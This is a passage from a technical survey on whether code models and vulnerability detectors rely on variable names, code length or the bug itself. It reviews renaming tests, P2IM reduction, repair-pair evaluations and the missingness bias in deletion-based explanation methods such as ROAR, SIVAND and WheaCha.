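Training only on placeholders helped most against misleading names but made the model worse on ordinary code. Training on the mixed data didn't make it worse on ordinary code and helped with placeholders, but hardly helped with misleading names. Users who suspect that names are misleading could use an ordinary program to replace them before giving the code to the model. Results from the task of choosing between two descriptions suggest that this would work well for some tasks, although it would also remove any accurate names.

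### Tests on newer models

All the models in Face/Off date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Three 2026 studies tested models newer than those in Face/Off, though not the latest.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the exact output of short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. They replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant names from popular Python projects, and separately restructured the code with changes such as replacing one form of loop with another.

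| Model | Original | Renamed | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro barely needed the names, so a strong model can follow code whose names are irrelevant. GPT-5.2 did unusually well on the exact questions in the benchmark and lost 20 points or more after almost any change, which suggests that its large drop after renaming had a cause other than dependence on names. Its accuracy fell to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues kept the code and changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% when they kept both and changed the prompt to mention types and errors. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, but they did not establish the cause. Across all 14 of their models, renaming lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2.

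Misleading names still affect some newer models in other tasks. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

### What a drop in performance shows

Relying on names is often reasonable. A function that multiplies two numbers might calculate a price or an area, and a reader can tell which only from the names. If a model summarizes such a function less well after renaming, it has lost real evidence of what the function does.

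How much names matter depends on the task. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names sharply worsened models' descriptions of what code is for, but left their predictions of what it does largely unchanged. People also depend on names to some extent. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), participants predicted the output of unaltered programs correctly in 40.5% of attempts. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with new variable names, 2.4 with deliberately misleading names and 6.3 with altered control flow.

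A drop in performance can also come from the test itself. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write specifications in TLA⁺, a language for describing how a system may behave. It replaced every name in 111 tasks with a random one. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 28% to 18%, and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%. Researchers often interpret such drops as evidence that a model had memorized the original answers.

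Most of the drop came from the grading. The checker looked for properties by name, and in 78 of the tasks it required at least one name that the model had never seen. One task required a property called `TypeOK`, a conventional name that a model could guess even though the description didn't mention it. After renaming, the checker required `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the specifications by their behavior, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and to zero for GPT-5.

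They then measured memorization directly by training two copies each of a Qwen model and a Gemma model on different halves of the tasks. Training on a task raised the probability that the model gave to the task's reference answer, and renaming removed about half of that gain. But renaming also lowered the success rate on tasks outside a copy's training half, by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 points for Gemma. Random names can thus make a task harder even when the model has not recently been trained on it, so not all of the drop can be attributed to memorization.

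## Checking whether a vulnerability detector relies on the vulnerability

Renaming tests check whether a model depends on names, which should not matter much. Researchers can also test whether a vulnerability detector depends on the bug itself, which should determine its output. Some datasets record exactly where each bug is, so researchers can remove the bug and see whether the detector still classifies the program as vulnerable.

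*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, by a team at IBM, does this by shrinking programs. Its method, P2IM, starts with a program that the detector correctly flags and runs delta debugging on the tokens. It accepts a shorter version only if three conditions hold:

1. The version compiles.
2. The detector still calls it vulnerable.
3. It contains either the original bug or no bug at all.

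Without condition 3, the search could create a new bug that would justify the warning. When P2IM can't delete anything more, a checker looks for the original bug in the remaining code. The IBM team used Infer, a Facebook tool that finds bugs by analyzing code without running it. Where Infer's result differed from the dataset's label for a bug, the team checked whether the buggy line was still there.

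### A bug that survives and a bug that does not

The first example is a short C function:

```
void foo(int a) {
    int b = 10;
    int buf[10];
    a + 3;
    buf[b] = 1;
}
```

The array `buf` has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, so the last statement writes past its end. P2IM's first successful deletion, at step 13, removes `a + 3;`. It stops at step 46 with a program that still overflows the array. Under P2IM, this result counts in the detector's favor.

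The second example comes from Juliet, a collection of synthetic test programs. It copies 11 characters into a space for 10:

```
for (i = 0; i < sourceLen + 1; i++) {
    data[i] = source[i];
}
```

A convolutional network that classifies 97.9% of Juliet programs correctly flags this one as vulnerable. P2IM cuts the loop down to `for (;;)` and deletes the copying statement. Nothing can overflow any more, but the network still predicts a vulnerability, so P2IM counts the prediction against the network. The shortened program loops forever, which is a different kind of bug, so Condition 3 evidently covers only the bugs that the checker looks for.

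### Signal-aware recall

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts a flagged program only if its reduced version still contains the bug. On s-bAbI, a set of synthetic C programs with buffer overflows, a graph network had a recall of 99.7% and a signal-aware recall of 62.7%. For 1,000 vulnerable programs, that means:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
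| Not flagged | 3 |
| Flagged, and the bug survives reduction | 627 |
| Flagged, but the bug does not survive | 370 |

A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, but its signal-aware recall would be near 0 because P2IM could shrink every program to an empty function. The graph network does much better than that, but more than a third of its correct warnings did not depend on the bug.

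The IBM team tested three kinds of network on s-bAbI, Juliet and real functions from five open-source projects on GitHub. The last column is signal-aware recall divided by recall.

| Programs | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Flagged programs that kept the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | convolutional | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| s-bAbI | recurrent | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| s-bAbI | graph | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
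| Juliet | convolutional | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | recurrent | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | graph | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | convolutional | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
| GitHub | recurrent | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| GitHub | graph | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

The gap between the two measures is about 37 percentage points on s-bAbI but only 9 on GitHub code. The IBM team suggests that this is because real code is more varied and has fewer artificial patterns to learn. The detectors still don't perform well on GitHub code, where their accuracy was only 57% to 60%.

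P2IM does not identify what a detector used instead of the bug. In Juliet, one candidate is the function name, because the vulnerable functions that the IBM team shows have "bad" in their names. The convolutional and recurrent networks receive a neutral placeholder for each name, but the graph network receives the names themselves, so it may be able to classify a function by its name.

### What a missing bug proves

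Suppose cue A in the either-cue model is the bug and cue B is a harmless variable name. When a program contains both, the order of deletion determines which one P2IM keeps, so the same detector can get full credit or none. If P2IM deletes the bug, the detector did not need it to flag that program. We can't conclude that the detector never uses the bug, because it would also flag a program with the bug and a different variable name.

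P2IM also deletes a lot of other code along with the bug. Since adding code can reverse a prediction, a detector that flags the bug-free fragment might still label the complete program safe if someone repaired only the bug. To show that a detector ignores bugs, a researcher would have to repair them in many complete programs and find that its scores don't change.

The bug can also survive in the reduced code when the detector doesn't rely on it. For example, a detector might flag every write to an array, safe or not. To preserve its warning on `foo`, P2IM has to keep `buf[b] = 1`, which needs both declarations to compile. The code would still compile without `= 10`, but `b` would have no value, which is a new bug, so a good checker would reject that change. The overflow therefore survives, and the test wrongly counts the detector as relying on it.

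### An upper bound, with conditions

The IBM team describes signal-aware recall as an upper bound because P2IM finds only a 1-minimal program. A smaller flagged program without the bug may exist, in which case the measure wrongly credits the detector. With a perfect checker, the measure is an upper bound on how often the detector flags a program but flags none of the bug-free programs that P2IM could have cut from it. It is not an upper bound on how often the bug affects the score, as the either-cue model shows.

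Requiring the shortened programs to compile also raises the share that kept the bug. P2IM could not shorten 13% of the GitHub programs that the convolutional network flagged, in every case because the shorter versions failed to compile. On Juliet, it could not shorten 14%, mostly because the programs needed Windows files and the researchers used Linux. An unshortened program still has its bug, so these cases presumably count in the detector's favor. Without them, the share would fall from 84% to about 82% on GitHub code and from 77% to 73% on Juliet.

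The choice of checker matters far more. In their follow-up, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) scored one graph network on Juliet in two ways. Its signal-aware recall was 12.8% with Infer alone and 48.4% with the more lenient method that also matches lines. In one program, the reducer deleted the name `memcpy` from a call that copies memory, which left `(data, source, 10 * sizeof(int));`. This line copies nothing, but line matching still gives the detector credit because part of the buggy line remains. A signal-aware recall therefore means little unless we know the checker, and we should not compare scores from different checkers.

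### Training on the reduced programs

Suneja and colleagues also used reduced programs to improve the detectors. They shrank each training program without using the detector, and kept every intermediate version that compiled and that Infer labeled as having either the original bug or none. The detector then trained on many close variants of the same program, some with the bug and some without. The reduction generated about nine times as many programs as the original training sets for s-bAbI and Juliet, and 53 times as many for the GitHub functions.

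For the graph network on Juliet, adding all of these programs raised signal-aware recall from 12.8% to 61.8%, or from 48.4% to 74.8% with the lenient checker. Recall stayed at about 99.9%. On s-bAbI, enlarging the training set by 50% was enough to raise signal-aware recall to almost 96% of recall, more than double the original ratio. On GitHub code, the ratio rose by only 13.3%, although recall improved by 22.1%. Adding the same number of ordinary programs did not help on Juliet and did not reliably help on s-bAbI, so the gains did not come simply from more data.

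However, the test favors this kind of training because the same reducer and checker produced both the training programs and the scores. A detector that had only learned to label bug-free fragments as safe would score higher, even if it classified complete programs exactly as before. The ordinary Juliet test could not show whether this had happened, because the detector's results on it were almost perfect before this training.

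### Repairing the bug in a complete function

More recent tests keep the whole function and repair the bug, running the detector on both the vulnerable function and its developers' fixed version. CFExplainer and similar tools have to search for an edit that reverses the prediction, but here the edit already exists and, if the dataset is right, changes the correct answer from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable".

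Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the training used vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and some used vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. Some also taught models to write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the range of results across the five models on vulnerable and repaired functions.

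| Safe examples in training | Reasoning | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | no | 97–98% | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| unrelated | yes | 46–69% | 40–65% | 3–6 |
| repaired | no | 57–78% | 46–68% | 5–11 |
| repaired | yes | 46–60% | 41–54% | 3–7 |

The models in the first row flagged only 22% to 30% of unrelated safe functions, so they looked like useful detectors until they were tested on repaired code. Huang and colleagues credit reasoning with reducing the false alarms. But the models that reasoned also missed many more real vulnerabilities, and they distinguished vulnerable functions from their repaired versions only slightly better, if at all (last column). Training on repaired functions, without reasoning, made the largest difference.

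The first row may exaggerate the problem. Both test sets draw on the same collection of vulnerable functions, yet these models flagged 80% to 85% of them in one test set and 97% to 98% in the other. This could happen if many functions in the second test set had been in the training data. The models might then have memorized vulnerable functions and flagged the repaired ones because they closely resembled them.

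#### The length of the repair

Repairs usually add code, so the two versions of a function differ in more than the bug. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four older detectors, including CodeBERT, more often gave the higher vulnerability score to the repaired version. When a repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in only 25.8% of pairs.

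The detectors had learned that long functions are more often vulnerable. In the training data, the rate rises from 0.27% among the shortest functions to 9.38% among the longest. The change in score after a repair therefore has two parts:

total change = effect of the repair at equal length + effect of the added length

If a repair lowers the score by 0.1 and the extra lines raise it by 0.2, the repaired version scores 0.1 higher, even though the detector responded correctly to the repair.

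To separate the effect of length from that of the vulnerability, Bian and colleagues inserted unrelated comments into the vulnerable versions of 133 functions. Originally, the repaired version was longer, and the vulnerable version scored higher in only 12% to 28% of pairs, depending on the detector. When the comments made the vulnerable version longer by the same margin, it scored higher in 59% to 91% of pairs. When both versions received the same comments, the repaired version still scored higher in most pairs, so the difference in length was responsible. Without this control, a repair test can make a detector seem insensitive to bugs when length has only masked its response. CodeBERT also reads only the first 510 tokens, and in vulnerable functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of repairs lie entirely beyond that point.

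#### Large language models

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran 68 language models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Flags only the vulnerable version | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
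| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

A model that flagged functions at random with probability p would get a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and exactly backwards with the same probability. So a coin flip would get 25% of pairs right, which is better than 65 of the 68 models, but it would also get 25% backwards. The difference between the first and last columns is therefore more informative, and for 37 of the models it was too small to distinguish from zero.

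Most models usually gave the vulnerable and repaired versions the same verdict, so their answers depended mainly on the code that the versions share. When the verdicts differed, Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B, so the stronger models do not ignore the vulnerability. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt and showed each function by itself, so their results do not cover systems that can explore a whole project.

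A model can reach even a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined the explanations of ten language models and found faulty reasoning behind 30.3% of their correct verdicts. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the repaired version.

#### Rewriting the code around the bug

A rewrite that leaves the bug in place should not change the detector's verdict. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), detectors do worse after researchers rename variables, reorder code or change its formatting. Huang and colleagues tried seven harmless changes, such as random function names and code that never runs. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for models trained without reasoning, but by about one point at most for those trained with it. The scores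 of the models trained with reasoning had less room to fall because they were lower to begin with. *LLMxCPG* (2025) gives the language model only the statements connected with a possible vulnerability, which filters out many irrelevant edits before they reach the model.

### Whether one function contains the answer

All these tests assume that a detector could tell from the code it receives whether that code is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked this assumption for three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labeled as vulnerable. They found that only 151 were vulnerable, and that confirming each of these required information from outside the function. For example, one TensorFlow function divides by its parameter `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero, but nothing in the function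 shows whether a caller can pass zero.

They also invented surrounding code that would make 82 of 90 functions labeled as safe vulnerable. This second result is less striking, since many harmless functions fail if a caller passes them absurd input. A function's code is still some evidence even when its context is missing. A function that never checks its input is more suspicious than one that does, even if nobody can be certain about either.

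Detectors can still score well without such evidence. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the word counts of each function. Its F1 score was 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, where the best published detector scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best scored 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector.

Missing context affects a comparison between two versions of the same function less. If a repair adds a check for zero, the repaired version should not get a higher vulnerability score, whatever the callers do. Wrong labels are a bigger problem here. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often change other functions to fit the fix, for instance by passing along an extra parameter, and datasets then label the old versions of those functions as vulnerable too. A detector is right to give both versions of such a function the same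 score, but the test counts this as a failure.

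## Separating missing evidence from unfamiliar input

Deleting code from a program removes information, but it also leaves a program unlike those in the training data. If the score then changes, either could be the cause. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives this code a score of 0.90 because nothing checks `n` before the copy:

```
if (debug) {
    log("copying");
}
copy(buf, input, n);
```

The `log` statement has nothing to do with the vulnerability, but deleting it leaves an empty block, which programmers rarely write.

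| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| original | 0.90 |
| `log("copying");` replaced with `count++;` | 0.89 |
| `log("copying");` deleted | 0.70 |

The replacement removes the same information as the deletion but leaves ordinary code, and it lowers the score by only 0.01. About 0.19 of the 0.20 drop after deletion therefore comes from the empty block. Deleting lines one at a time would assign an effect of 0.20 to an irrelevant line.

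Such errors can all shift predictions toward the same label. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a model that correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan but labels it "healthy" when they black out other parts of the scan. They measure this bias by how much the mix of predicted labels changes when they remove random parts of many inputs. For a vulnerability detector, such a change would be harder to interpret, because deleting random lines sometimes removes the vulnerability.

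### Confident predictions from nonsense

On unfamiliar input, a model can also keep a prediction that should have changed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least influential word from a text for as long as the prediction held. SIVAND later shortened programs in a similar way. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage about Nikola Tesla. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

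People could not do this, and their scores on questions about such passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they saw the shortened versions. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to overconfidence in the models, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about nonsense. They trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, which barely changed accuracy on complete ones. After this training, the average shortened question had 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and the Tesla question was shortened to "spend Astor money on ?".

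A second network with a different design showed some of the same behavior. In a task with three possible labels, Feng and colleagues gave it 50 shortened inputs per label, and it made the same prediction as the first network for 81.3% of them. A network that always chose one label would have matched only a third. The two networks had probably learned some of the same patterns from the data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the researcher's edit is what changes a single trained model's score, and they reject the claim that the cause is ambiguous. They see the problem as readers expecting an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On unfamiliar inputs, the score also depends on the model's random initialization and the designer's settings.

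They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A researcher explains each prediction by masking the word, so every explanation compares the word's score with the score for the mask alone. No training example contained a mask, so the data did not determine the mask's score.

The problem grows as more of the input is removed. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that, on three language tasks, deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. The problem is therefore more serious for methods that test short fragments, such as SIVAND and WheaCha, than for one-at-a-time deletion. Code may be more sensitive to small deletions than prose, though, because a single missing bracket can stop it from parsing.

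### Valid code and natural replacements

The simplest remedy is to accept only programs that parse or, as in P2IM, compile. SIVAND's results with code2vec showed that this blocks most reductions and leaves code that may remain only because the program wouldn't parse without it. Valid code can still be unfamiliar to the model. The empty block in the example parses, so this rule would not have prevented the error.

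Replacing the code with natural code, as Cito and colleagues do with a masked language model, would have prevented this problem. But the replacement can add new evidence. Suppose a program contains cue A, `read`, but not cue B, `buf`. If the language model replaces `read` with `buf`, the either-cue model still predicts the label, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that `read` did not matter.

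The language model may also put back the word that the researcher removed. Pham and colleagues studied a method called input marginalization, which averages the classifier's score over the likely replacements r:

effect = score(original) − Σ p(r) × score(input with r)

The replacements came from BERT, a natural-language model whose design CodeBERT follows. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gives the missing word "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The original phrase therefore gets 99.97% of the weight in the average, so the effect of "hot" on the score cannot exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier depends on it. The effect stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers.

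BERT's top prediction was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset, so using it as the replacement would leave the input unchanged. This would probably happen more often with code, because brackets, keywords and repeated names are easy to predict. Excluding the original word would force a change, but when BERT assigns nearly all the probability to that word, the alternatives are all implausible.

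Researchers cannot easily tell whether deleting or replacing words gives better explanations, because the usual tests of explanations also remove words. Pham and colleagues found that input marginalization did worse than plain deletion when the test deleted words, but better when the test replaced them using BERT. Tests that retrained the classifier gave no evidence that replacement was better for single words. When about half of the words were missing, natural replacements gave a small but consistent improvement. Replacement therefore seems most useful when many words are removed, where plain deletion does the most damage.

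### ROAR and other kinds of retraining

A third remedy is to make incomplete inputs familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to compare explanation methods for images:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
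2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop suggests a better ranking.

One experiment tested whether retraining was necessary by removing 90% of the pixels at random. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore did not come from losing information needed to classify the images.

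Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models for each setting. They acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant clue is removed.

Suppose every training program with the label contains both cues, and no other program contains either. If a researcher deletes cue A everywhere and retrains, the new model can learn the label perfectly from cue B. Accuracy does not fall, so cue A appears unimportant. Cue A is indeed unnecessary for learning the label from this data, but the original toy model requires both cues and cannot predict the label without it.

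The new model can also learn from the gaps left by removed code. If an explanation method removes a call to `memcpy` from vulnerable programs and something else from safe ones, the shape of the gap reveals the label. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem as "class information leakage". *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a second weakness, that smoothing the importance scores changes the result even though it adds no information about the model.

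In the original ROAR experiments, many popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of this to information left in the image. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so parts that count against the predicted label remain, and a new model can learn the label from them. Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked parts and retrain only the final classification layer, which is about 100 times faster than retraining the whole model and leaves most of the original model unchanged.

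A developer who is still building a model can include incomplete inputs in its training data. For each training example, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points.

This training also changed which fragments looked sufficient. In one task, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that preserved the model's prediction. The ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident on the best sets than on the full text, while the specially trained model was 15.4 points less confident. A fragment may therefore seem to contain all the evidence only because the model never learned how uncertain to be about fragments.

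Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining by correcting the model's outputs. Their tool, MCal, multiplies the raw label scores by a table of numbers and adds a constant to each result. They fit the table and constants so that predictions on incomplete inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. A detector with two labels needs only six numbers, but a model that predicts one of 10,000 method names would need about 100 million, or 20,000 in a simplified version. This correction pushes predictions back toward the original even when the removed part was the evidence for it, so it could hide some of the effects a researcher wants to measure.

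### WheaCha's retraining check

Wang and colleagues faced this problem because their tool, HuoYan, tests fragments as short as one statement. They wanted the benefits of retraining without explaining a different model, so they compared the explanations from before and after:

1. They ran HuoYan's Reduce stage on the training programs, then randomly removed or changed expressions in the resulting fragments to create more.
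2. They gave each fragment the label of the program it came from. For a fragment of the `addItem` method, this was `addItem`.
3. They asked two people whether the label suited the fragment, and approved it only if both agreed. The participants were 458 students and 84 professional developers.
4. They gave rejected fragments a new label that did not occur in the original data.
5. They added the approved fragments and an equal number of rejected ones to the data, then retrained the model.
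6. They explained the same test programs with the original and retrained models and compared the results. They did this for both WheaCha and SIVAND.

Wang and colleagues added about 1.9 million fragments across four datasets. With two judgments per fragment, that is at least 7,000 judgments per participant, or about 20 hours of work at ten seconds each.

In the table, "identical" means the explanation was the same before and after retraining, and "distinct" means it was entirely different. The remaining explanations came from the same piece of code but differed in detail.

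| Model and data | WheaCha identical | WheaCha distinct | SIVAND identical | SIVAND distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, small Java dataset | 92.5% | 3.9% | 46.2% | 29.9% |
| code2vec, medium Java dataset | 96.8% | 0.8% | 37.8% | 31.4% |
| seq-GNN, small Java dataset | 94.8% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 22.6% |
| seq-GNN, medium Java dataset | 97.3% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| GGNN, C# | 93.9% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 35.2% |
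| CodeBERT, Java | 96.5% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 21.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that WheaCha's explanations are valid despite the unfamiliar fragments, and that SIVAND's are not.

#### Does agreement show that the original explanation was right?

Retraining may have produced some of the agreement. Suppose code2vec originally predicted the name `addItem` for the fragment `mItems.add(dummyItem)` only because of a quirk in how it handles very short programs. Two people approve the name as reasonable, and the retrained model learns from this fragment and others like it that `addItem` is correct. The fragment is enough for both models to predict `addItem`, so their explanations match even though the original prediction came from a quirk.

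Training on the rejected fragments teaches the model not to give the original label to code that people found unconvincing. If the wheat had often consisted of such code, many explanations should have changed, so the high agreement is some evidence that the wheat usually made sense to programmers. It does not show that the original model relied on the wheat in complete programs.

A stronger test would add approved fragments for only half of the method names and compare explanations for the other half. Agreement on those names could not come from teaching the model their labels. It would also help to retrain the model on the original data alone, from a different random start, because we do not know how often either method's explanations change without added fragments.

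That comparison matters especially for SIVAND. When several sets of tokens are sufficient, a small change in one score can lead its search to a different set. In the either-cue model, SIVAND could report `read` before retraining and `buf` afterwards, although each cue was sufficient both times. The added fragments also came from WheaCha's procedure, so they probably resemble its queries more closely than SIVAND's, though Wang and colleagues say they resemble both.

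The check also tests sufficiency better than necessity, because the necessity test uses an almost complete program, while the added training examples were short fragments. Some of these programs may therefore still be unfamiliar to the retrained model, though a program missing one or two statements is less unusual than a single statement alone.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fragments were familiar to the models even before retraining, because the models learn small local patterns. This explanation is plausible for code2vec, since deleting a statement leaves many of the program's syntax-tree paths intact. It is less convincing for CodeBERT, because each token's representation depends on the tokens around it.

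### When behavior on fragments matters

Results on fragments can also be read as plain facts about how a model behaves. Rabin and colleagues showed that code2vec predicts `onCreate` for `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to predict or exploit its behavior. Models also receive incomplete code in real use, for instance when an editor sends one an unfinished function to complete.

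This defense works for claims about what the model does with fragments, but claims about what the model used in the complete program need further evidence, such as Wang and colleagues' test of copying the wheat into unrelated methods.

The defense is stronger for models that learned from incomplete code, but only for the kinds of gaps they saw in training. CodeBERT learned to fill in masked tokens, so masking a few tokens should affect it less than deleting them. Hase and colleagues found that two similar language models usually handled masks better than deletions. A program that stops halfway is normal input for a large language model, but one with unmarked gaps in the middle is not, unless the model's training included such programs.

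A model that performs well on complete inputs may still behave poorly on partial ones. Vafa and colleagues trained two models to predict whether 0 or 1 was more common among 17 random binary digits, and trained one of them with random gaps in the input. Both did equally well on complete strings. When most digits were missing, only the model trained with gaps was unsure of the answer, as it should have been.

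Larger models can have the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues found missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, when it answered medical questions. However, they replaced missing words with "UNKWORDS", which is probably more disruptive than leaving them out.

Some evidence suggests removal tests can still be informative for language models. Nguyen found that deleting tokens in order of their attribution lowered the probability of the model's next token faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the predictions tested. When Nguyen added tokens back, the attribution order did better than random order for 78%. If unfamiliarity alone had caused the changes, the choice of tokens should have made little difference. Researchers who cannot retrain a model can therefore use random deletions of the same size as a control that takes little compute.

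Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models may keep giving the same answer from general knowledge after the evidence is gone, or refuse to answer because the text looks strange. Keeping the input familiar does not prevent the first problem. If someone deletes "ascending" from a request for a function that sorts numbers in ascending order, the model will probably write the same function, because ascending order is the usual default. The word will seem to have no effect, even if the model would have followed any order the request specified. Changing "ascending" to "descending" would test whether the model follows the specified order, and the request would still read naturally.

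## Comparing explanations from different methods

Two correct explanations of the same prediction may have no tokens in common. For example, a reducer that returns `read` for the either-cue model could just as well have returned `buf`. Researchers use several measures of quality to choose between explanations. Let S be the tokens that an explanation highlights in a program P of n tokens, and v(S) the model's score for the original prediction when only S is left. Let T be the tokens that another method highlights, and H the tokens that people choose. Let S′ be the explanation of a harmlessly rewritten version of P, with each token matched to its counterpart in P.

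- Size: |S| / n
- Score kept by the explanation alone: v(S) / v(P)
- Score lost on its removal: v(P) − v(P∖S)
- Overlap with another method: |S ∩ T| / |S|
- Coverage of human choices: |S ∩ H| / |H|
- Stability: |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|
- Query cost: the number of times the method runs the model

The score kept measures how sufficient an explanation is, and the score lost measures how necessary it is. Researchers often call both measures "fidelity".

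The following program has ten tokens, including both cues of the either-cue model:

```
read ( ) ; x = buf + 1 ;
```

Suppose attention gives its highest weights to `x` and `buf`, and a programmer marks `x`, `=` and `buf` as important. After the harmless rewrite, which puts the second statement first, the same two tokens still have the highest attention weights. The table compares attention with delta debugging and with the wheat, which an exhaustive search finds by testing the smallest selections first.

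| Measure | Delta debugging: `read` | Wheat: `read`, `buf` | Attention: `x`, `buf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Score kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score lost on removal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap with attention | 0 | ½ | not applicable |
| Coverage of the programmer's tokens | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Stability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs of the model | 4 | 25 | 1 |

Delta debugging gives the smallest explanation, but it returns `buf` instead of `read` after the rewrite, so its stability is 0. The wheat is the only explanation whose removal makes the model lose the label. Attention needs the least computation and its explanation best matches the programmer's, although it includes `x`, which has no effect on the model. The two score measures also favor long explanations. Highlighting all ten tokens would get a perfect result on both, so a comparison is fair only between explanations of the same size.

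### SIVAND and attention

Rabin and colleagues measured how many of the tokens in SIVAND's reduced programs also received high attention. For a reduced program with k tokens, they took the k tokens with the most attention and calculated the overlap. In code2vec and code2seq, attention weights apply to syntax-tree paths, so the researchers collected tokens from the highest-weighted paths until they had k. They concluded that attention and reduction share a large portion of their tokens.

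Some overlap would occur by chance. A random choice of k tokens out of n includes each remaining token with probability k/n, so it shares k/n of them on average. We can correct for this with

(observed overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for identical sets. SIVAND deleted about 62% of tokens for code2vec and 61% for code2seq, so k/n is about 38% and 39%. For the transformer, the table uses the average reduction across all the models, about 63%, because the transformer's own figure leaves out tokens that SIVAND could not delete.

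| Model | Observed overlap | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 64.0% | 38% | 0.42 |
| code2seq | 72.6% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Transformer | 85.9% | about 37% | about 0.78 |

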